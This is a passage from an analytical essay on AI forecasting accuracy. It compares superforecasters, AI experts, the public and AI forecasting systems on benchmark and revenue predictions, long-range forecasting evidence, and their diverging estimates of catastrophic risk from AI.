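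Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer about 81% of the time on average, so the respondents were well calibrated as a group.

The forecasters did less well on other questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

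The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. OpenAI raised the ratings for cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. The median respondent had put the chances of these increases at 60%, 65% and 30%, respectively. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Respondents had to predict how OpenAI would apply its own rules as well as what its models could do. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

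#### When people answered

In late December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. If one group had mostly answered before the announcement and another after it, their scores would have differed a lot even if they were equally skilled. Minerva caused the same problem in Steinhardt's comparison and in the first stage of the tournament.

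In AI Digest's survey, respondents' beliefs about AI timelines made little difference to their accuracy. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but those with later timelines scored slightly better, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Screening respondents for short timelines would therefore not have improved the benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI.

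AI Digest did not ask superforecasters or academic experts the same questions, so its survey cannot show whether its readers were better forecasters than either group. AI Digest has opened a survey for 2026.

### LEAP's forecasts against results

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later reviewed some of its forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and the institute's own posts give these figures:

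| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Experts 14% | At least 33%, around the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Most people below Todd's own 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's task time horizon at 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

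Because the year isn't over, these comparisons have a bias similar to that of date questions that resolve early. Some forecasts can already be shown to be too low, but none can be shown to be too high until the end of December. For example, Todd thinks his forecast that revenue from leading AI companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high. This bias cannot explain the FrontierMath result, because a forecast below 32% was already more than 60 points too low with three months left.

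#### Programming and mathematics

The median expert expected the best LiveCodeBench Pro score to reach 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, about five years ahead of the median forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

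The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounts to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two problems that no AI system had solved before.

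Panellists' forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030, far above the median expert's forecast. An organiser who had identified those superforecasters in advance would have had a much better forecast, but one result on 15 problems is too little evidence to select them for the next question.

AI Digest's self-selected readers seem to have forecast FrontierMath scores more accurately than LEAP's screened panel. The readers expected 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, most LEAP forecasters still expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The readers may have been partly lucky, though. Their survey gave o3's score as about 25%, which was OpenAI's own figure, but Epoch AI, whose evaluations determined the result, had measured about 19%. The higher figure probably raised the readers' forecasts.

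#### METR's task time horizon

On METR's measure, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts, both for the end of 2026 and for eight-hour tasks. In 2022, experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters.

When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This result was already above the public's median forecast. With more than seven months left, the longest horizon needed to rise only another 10% to pass the experts' median and 13% to pass the superforecasters'. All three medians will therefore probably be too low, but the experts' and superforecasters' medians were so close that the final figure will be weak evidence of which group forecasts better. Panellists who answered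 in the survey's last three days could have seen the Mythos result.

The superforecasters may have learned from earlier underestimates, or METR's regular charts may have made the trend easier to extrapolate. LEAP's superforecasters also may not be the same people who took part in 2022. The change is not yet a general reversal, since the Forecasting Research Institute found in late 2025 that the two groups usually gave similar forecasts and that, when they differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

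### Todd's scoring

In his October 2026 review, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. His conclusions agree with the institute's 2022 results on AI benchmarks, but his method is much looser.

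Todd chose the questions after he knew most of the outcomes. He started with informal predictions from an article he published in March 2025 and five of his own LEAP forecasts. He then added other people's forecasts on the same subjects, a survey of researchers, and statements by company leaders. The groups did not all answer the same questions, and he did not use a common scoring rule.

His selection includes predictions he got wrong. He judges that about half of his informal predictions were too slow, and that two of the five LEAP results showed more progress than his stated ranges allowed for. But a review of the subjects an AI forecaster made predictions about is likely to contain many benchmarks and few subjects on which progress was disappointing.

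Company leaders' forecasts are particularly hard to score because they seldom include probabilities. Todd suggests that someone who heard these leaders predict an event in six months should have expected it in six to 18 months. At the upper end of that range, the event takes three times as long as predicted. Todd worked out this correction after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new statements before anyone used it.

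Some of his figures also differ from the institute's:

| | Todd | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least 33%, soon after 20 December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon reaches 3 hours | April 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Typical forecast of that horizon for the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters, 3 for the public |

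On a set of 15 problems, 53% would mean eight correct answers instead of five, so Todd may have used a different model or set of problems. For METR's measure, he may have used the date of the model rather than the date METR published its result. The last row matters more for comparing groups, because rounding every group's median to 3 hours hides that superforecasters gave the highest median on this question, which does not fit Todd's overall ranking.

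#### Mathematics and revenue

The most extreme miss in Todd's review was a forecast about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and doing so could take several years, so the question has not strictly resolved.

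Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. One correct prediction among so many public ones is weak evidence of skill.

Whether a forecast looks too cautious or too aggressive can depend on the measure used to judge it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But according to an update that Todd cites, events overall have moved only 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario.

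#### Economic effects

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds no such effects. He made the same prediction in March 2025.

This success is weak evidence that any group forecasts better than the others, because nearly all of them expected small effects. Caution also helps forecasters on questions like these, and the same caution led superforecasters to give the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance.

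Forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were more accurate than those for mathematics but still slightly low. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

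## Whether a short-term record carries over to longer horizons and other questions

The AI questions that people most want answered may take decades to resolve, far longer than those that have resolved so far. A few studies on topics other than AI have compared forecasters at different horizons, up to 25 years. AI systems that forecast well on short-term questions now raise the same problem of whether that accuracy carries over to longer horizons.

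### Accuracy by horizon in the Good Judgment Project

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics. According to the Hindustan Times, the same study found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

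Open Philanthropy reproduced a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report that shows a similar pattern. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing.

The chart uses a measure called AUC. Each event that happened is paired with each event that didn't, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the event that happened. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so someone who gives 2% to everything that happens and 1% to everything that doesn't has a perfect AUC, although the forecasts would be useless to anyone who needed to know how likely the events were.

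The long-horizon results also come from the minority of questions that stayed open long enough, and those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Even if the 300-day result is correct, it is consistent with very different levels of accuracy over decades. Superforecasters may be able to forecast five times as far ahead as other people with the same accuracy, which would make their 25-year forecasts as good as other people's five-year forecasts. Or they may have a fixed advantage of 240 days, which would make their 25-year forecasts only as good as other people's forecasts for 24 years and four months. Data that stop at about a year cannot show which is right.

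### Why long-range records are scarce

A well-designed experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, so Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for old forecasts that he could score immediately. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a program that can only pass IQ tests would count. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources for the true figure disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

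The old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There was usually no simple rule to compare them with, so a forecaster could build an excellent record by predicting the obvious. Organisers often had no plan to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, but it had many of the same problems. He knew of no study that avoided them and scored a large, varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. An organiser who wants to choose forecasters for an AGI question by their record on ten-year questions will therefore find almost nobody who has one.

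### Political forecasts scored after 25 years

The best exception so far is a later paper, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions.

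The study compared specialists with highly educated people from other fields. It counted 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 as experts on nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the 34 as experts on borders. The last column of the table gives the score for always forecasting the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Scores are on the 0-to-1 Brier scale:

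| Subject and horizon | Non-experts | Experts | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

At every horizon, experts forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-experts but had no advantage on borders. At 25 years, the nuclear experts gave higher probabilities than non-experts in cases where a country did go nuclear (an average of 72%, compared with 52%) and lower ones in the other cases (9%, compared with 13%), so they were not simply more alarmist. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts have firmer principles to work from in the physics of building a bomb than in the political science of borders.

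The nuclear result depends on very few events. The reported difference is highly significant (p < 0.001) over 126 combinations of country and period, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The three horizons also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 test counts as a success at 5, 10 and 25 years for the people who forecast it in 1997, so a good five-year forecast automatically improved their 25-year score. After the first five years, North Korea was the only new nuclear state left for the 1997 group to predict. The 1988 group, which had only four experts, made its forecasts about ten years or more before all three tests.

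The study also tests expertise rather than track records, so it does not show whether the people with the best five-year scores, whatever their field, went on to have the best 25-year scores. The nuclear forecasts could hardly have shown this, because only one of the 42 five-year questions resolved "yes".

Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly to give long-range forecasters a chance, and they accept that this biases the sample. AI capabilities have changed quickly, and an AGI question asks about something that has never happened, whereas several countries had already built nuclear weapons before Pakistan did. The result is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can forecast AI that far ahead.

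#### How short and long forecasts can come apart

A person can be right about the next five years and wrong about the next 25. If the risk in each period is f and stays constant, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 10% risk over five years becomes 41% over 25. Suppose these are the true figures, and two hypothetical forecasters answer as follows:

| | 5 years | 25 years | Expected penalty at 5 years | Expected penalty at 25 years |
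|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 15% | 0 | 0.07 |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 40% | 0.04 | Almost 0 |

An organiser who screened on the five-year answers would keep the first forecaster, whose 25-year answer is far too low. Most people in the study who gave at least 10% for five years made the same mistake, raising their later forecasts by less than the formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula, which is some reason to expect good short-range forecasters to make better long-range forecasts too. But the formula assumes a constant risk, so people who follow it may do worse if the risk suddenly changes. Tetlock and colleagues therefore suggest there may be a trade-off between accuracy at short and long horizons.

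The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. The proliferation experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 13% for the others, and scored better because no war happened. If one had happened in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 over the 10-year and 25-year questions, compared with 0.73 for the others. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so choosing between them would have made little difference to that forecast.

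Combining forecasts helped most at the 25-year horizon. A more elaborate method designed to pool forecasters' separate knowledge did best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average did slightly better at 25. The researchers think forecasters' disagreements at the longest horizon were mostly noise. If the same is true of AI timelines, having enough forecasters may matter more than finding the best-informed ones.

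### AI systems chosen on short questions

AI forecasting systems are a new case of selection by short-term accuracy, because their developers usually judge them on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) bases its claim on systems from the companies Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, which were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. With p-values from 0.14 to 0.41, the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a remaining lead for the superforecasters.

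Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Forecasters on these questions see the current market price, and some systems may do little more than repeat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and Dominus found that none had beaten the price after adjusting for the number of tests. A system that scores well by staying close to a good crowd's forecast can't do so on a question that no crowd has answered.

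On 5 September 2026, an AI system won one of Metaculus' seasonal cups for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The cup attracted hundreds of entrants, but the Hindustan Times notes that the humans among them were not necessarily the world's best and that the contest lasted only four months. The scoring gave most points to those who were closest to the right answer for longest, which suits a program that can update at any hour. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

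When Metaculus compared teams of AI systems with teams of its own top forecasters, the humans led in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and three of the four leads were statistically significant. Those systems are now old, so the results say little about the 2026 winner. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which brings together 11 Metaculus analyses, also describes two cases in which good scores failed to carry over:

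- One AI system slightly beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.093 to the crowd's 0.095. In an informal check, another researcher could not reproduce the result on a different set of questions.
- Metaculus adjusted a system's instructions until its forecasts were closer to the crowd's. On about 350 new questions, scored against real outcomes, the adjusted version averaged 2.76 points and the original 4.71.

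The second case is a reason for caution about screening people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's, although this worked well in the ACE tournament. A measure that identifies good forecasters may stop doing so once someone optimises for it.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog Astral Codex Ten that, in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. They thought current systems were still behind top superforecasters and expected better measurements within a few months. This account is second-hand and comes without published scores, so it is only weak evidence of the gap's size.

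Causal questions are harder still. Suppose forecasters think a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. They may expect the opposition's policies to harm the economy, or they may expect voters to turn to the opposition when the economy is already getting worse. The same ambiguity affects AI policy, since a government may pass a strict safety law because danger signs have already appeared. In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the institute's researchers use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times.

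AI systems, like people, have had difficulty forecasting AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced its still unvalidated Navier–Stokes solution. The institute's staff said that telling a system to assume short timelines doesn't help, because it raises all its AI forecasts without working out what the assumption implies.

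Current systems are too new for anyone to have tested them on long horizons. An ideal shortcut would be to test a model trained without any data from recent decades on forecasting those decades. Asking an ordinary model to pretend it lacks that data is no substitute. One study cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* found a 52% gap in Brier score when models that might have seen the answers were asked to ignore them.

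### Designing a test of transfer

A proper test would choose forecasters on one set of questions and score them on later sets that each differ in a single respect. It would also include a random sample of the forecasters who were not chosen. If the organiser chose people on geopolitical questions with a horizon of three months, the later sets could be:

| Later questions | What has changed | What a smaller lead would suggest |
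|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics, 3 months | Nothing | Luck in the original ranking |
| Geopolitics, 3 years | Horizon | Skill that fades with distance |
| AI capabilities, 3 months | Subject | Skill that depends on the subject |
| Geopolitics, 3 months, conditional | Form of question | Difficulty with conditional reasoning |

The first row separates regression to the mean from the other effects. Suppose the chosen group leads by 1.2 standard deviations on new questions of the original kind and by 0.4 on the three-year questions. If both sets measure skill equally reliably, the correlation between the two skills is the second lead divided by the first, or about one-third. This correlation is c in the earlier transfer formula, and no study has yet measured it for AI timelines.

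Existing comparisons change several things at once. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters moved from geopolitics to AI and climate technology, and from horizons of months to horizons of years. Their weak results on AI could be due to either change. On ForecastBench, humans and AI systems answered different questions in different years. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which could fix that mismatch. But the round would not test whether short-term accuracy carries over to longer horizons unless some questions ran for much longer. Good Judgment has proposed a new contest with several horizons, continuous updating and topics chosen by decision-makers.

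The choice of questions could still favour one side. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that believers in long-range forecasting and sceptics should each nominate difficult but fair questions for the other, and state their expectations in advance. If sceptics gave a 10% chance that experts would have a sizeable advantage beyond 25 years and believers gave it 50%, finding such an advantage would multiply the odds in favour of the believers' view by five.

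A test that began now would produce three-year results in late 2029 and ten-year results in 2036. By then, developers will probably have replaced today's AI systems many times, so a good result would be stronger evidence for the method used to choose the systems than for any system still available.

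## Estimates of catastrophic risk from screened and unscreened groups

Experts and superforecasters gave AGI dates only a few years apart, but they disagree far more about whether AI will kill people on a huge scale. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants gave probabilities for two outcomes. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans would die within five years, and extinction meant that the population would fall below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for AI:

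| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The experts also placed more than a third of that risk before 2050, compared with less than a tenth for the superforecasters.

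The superforecasters and experts seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe suggests that an AI catastrophe would have roughly an 18% chance of ending in extinction according to the superforecasters, and 25% according to the experts. These figures are approximate because a ratio of medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios.

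The median expert across the tournament's fields gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which also reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect a general outlook instead of knowledge about AI.

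### Months of argument

The tournament's discussions changed few minds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still held the same views.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no outcome was likely to embarrass them. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

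The format may have contributed to the lack of movement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. The lack of movement is therefore only weak evidence that the two sides had run out of useful arguments.

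### Short-run accuracy and views on risk

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the most accurate forecasters shared a view of the long-run risk, which would have been a reason to trust that view. It divided participants into quartiles by accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and compared the quartiles' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

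A null result like this is still compatible with a moderate relationship. If the test included all 169 participants and found a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.15. One standard deviation in people's estimates could plausibly be a factor of ten when answers range from far below 1% to well above 10%. In that case, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that the typical estimate in the most accurate quartile was 2.4 times as high as in the least accurate one. The test could easily miss a difference that large in either direction.

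The analysis could probably detect an eightfold difference in risk estimates, like the one between superforecasters and AI experts, because such a difference would require a correlation of about 0.35. But luck also affects accuracy scores. If half the variation in scores came from luck, the interval would allow a 3.5-fold difference between the most and least skilled quartiles. If 85% came from luck, even an eightfold difference could go unnoticed.

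Keeping only the tournament's most accurate participants would therefore have had no reliable effect on its risk estimates. Choosing between superforecasters and AI experts, however, changes the extinction estimate eightfold. The two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, so short-run accuracy is no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

The accuracy score also combined AI with climate technology and other subjects. A score for AI alone might correlate differently with views on AI risk, but it would be based on only a few closely linked questions.

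### Why waiting will not settle it

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be very weak evidence about which group was right. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. Extinction would favour the experts by a factor of eight, but no one would be alive to use that evidence. If humanity survives, someone who started out thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right would be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 110 independent results of this kind.

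The table shows the same calculation for two other questions. The last asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | If it doesn't happen, factor favouring superforecasters | Confidence in superforecasters' figure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 1.03 | 50.7% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 1.11 | 52.7% |
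| AGI by 2030 | 9% | 1% | 1.09 | 52.1% |

If AGI arrived by 2030, that would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but mainly as evidence about timelines. The groups also disagree about what would happen afterwards.

In the survey that followed the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave 1%, up from 0.225% without that condition, and the AI experts gave 6%, up from 2%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the condition and six times with it, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that AGI was coming.

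### How the combining rule changes the effect of screening

Estimates of catastrophe vary so much between people that the choice of average can matter as much as the choice of forecasters. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 30%:

| Forecasters included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 7.28% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Without the highest | 1.6% | 0.65% | 0.6% |
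| With a second person who says 30% | 11.07% | 3% | 2.5% |

The last column shows the combined forecast, calculated by converting each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the fifth root (for five people) and converting the result back to a probability.

Dropping the person who forecasts 30% cuts the mean by more than three-quarters and the median by about a third. A screen that favours people close to the crowd would probably drop that person first.

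If the organiser thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right probability, the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean, 7.28%. One person contributes 6 percentage points of that. The median depends only on that person's estimate being above 1%, not on how far above. However, recruiting one more worried person would triple the median, because the middle answers are so far apart.

The form of the question can affect estimates even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Estimates were much lower when people saw example odds of rare events. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since the experts had mostly formed views beforehand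 and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a tiny fraction of the effect in the experiment could be larger than the gap between the groups.

### Good forecasters who disagree

Samotsvety (2022), the group Steinhardt had paid for benchmark forecasts, estimated a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A misaligned AI pursues goals that people did not intend. Samotsvety invited most of its members because of their strong forecasting records, and a few are also superforecasters. Its estimate is still about 12 times the 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that the tournament's superforecasters gave.

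The two questions differ, since an AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity. Both groups also made more closely comparable forecasts that assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, using similar definitions of AGI. On that assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, while the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Existential catastrophe is still a broader category than extinction, but different expectations about when AGI will arrive cannot explain this gap.

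Samotsvety's combined figures also don't show how much its forecasters disagreed. The 11 forecasters gave takeover probabilities from 3% to 91.5%. To combine them, the group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

#### Recruitment from communities with prior views

Some of Samotsvety's members joined through social connections, which brought in more people from effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat. Five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining gave a combined takeover estimate of 14%. This is much lower than the group's 25% but more than six times the tournament superforecasters' catastrophe estimate. The five had also discussed a report on AI risk with their colleagues at several weekly meetings, so their answers were not fully independent.

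The experts' median estimate depends partly on where the institute found its experts. In the tournament, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the extreme case where all of those experts gave higher estimates than the rest, the median for all experts would equal the 86th percentile among the other 58%. The real effect was probably smaller, and people may join the movement because they have studied the risks.

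Dropouts may have changed the sample further. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could cause extinction, but nobody has tested this.

Who takes part may also affect forecasts on an open platform such as Metaculus. The Metaculus figures that Hadshar lists, 4% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction by 2100, fall between those of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts. For a catastrophe from any cause, Metaculus users gave 30% in summer 2022, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because the site is popular with people already worried about existential risk. Metaculus users' estimate for AI more than doubled over the following year, while most of the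 tournament forecasters whom the institute contacted again did not change theirs.

Another reader pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus both did well in Astral Codex Ten's forecasting contests and have higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The sample is too small and socially connected to show that better forecasters are more worried, but it does show that screening for a good record can produce either a high or a low estimate, depending on where the organiser looks for forecasters.

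### The case for each group

Superforecasters have assigned accurate probabilities in many fields, and they may be less prone than specialists to the groupthink of a single field. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* prefers their estimates because people with lower risk estimates were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, people with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and the little evidence on experts' long-range records suggests that experts overestimate risks.

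Part of that last piece of evidence comes from a project Gary Ackerman described in 2014. Futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates implied 2.75 attacks, but the outcome was closer to the bottom of their ranges. But the test was small. Even if 2.75 had been the right expectation, there would have been about a 24% chance of one attack or none. The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks, which resolved after the essay appeared, count against extending its argument to AI.

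Those benchmark results are the best evidence for trusting the AI experts. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by 2024, while a 2023 leak suggested that training GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. If superforecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do, they may underestimate the danger too.

But knowing how fast AI will improve is different from knowing whether it will kill people, as the survey answers that assumed AGI show. The experts' knowledge of AI may also have been limited. The institute classified people by their publications and work history, and McCluskey, who met only a fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Grace and colleagues say they know of no unusual forecasting skill even among the AI researchers they surveyed.

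Much of the disagreement comes from different starting assumptions. Superforecasters tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long chains of theoretical argument. They also pointed out how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places. More worried participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, and they argued that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once.

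A good record on geopolitical questions is little help in choosing between these starting points. When the tournament's questions had clear historical data, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, both groups used it and gave similar answers, but their forecasts diverged on events without precedent.

For some decisions, the choice of group matters less than the gap between their probabilities suggests. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. For a $50 billion budget in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in their final answer.

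### Reciprocal scoring

In standard reciprocal scoring, the organiser randomly divides accurate forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast, so the predictions can be scored within days. For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used a variant in which participants predicted the forecasts of both experts and superforecasters.

Reciprocal scoring has experimental support on questions whose answers can be checked. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to be scored by this method or on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

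The method works only if forecasters' best strategy is to work out the right answer and expect the other team to do the same. Forecasters who can agree on a number in advance, or who all expect each other to make a lazy guess, can score well without thinking about the question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore call the method a "silver standard" that organisers should check against real outcomes wherever possible.

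Screening by reciprocal score would have lowered the tournament's estimates for 2100, especially the experts':

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
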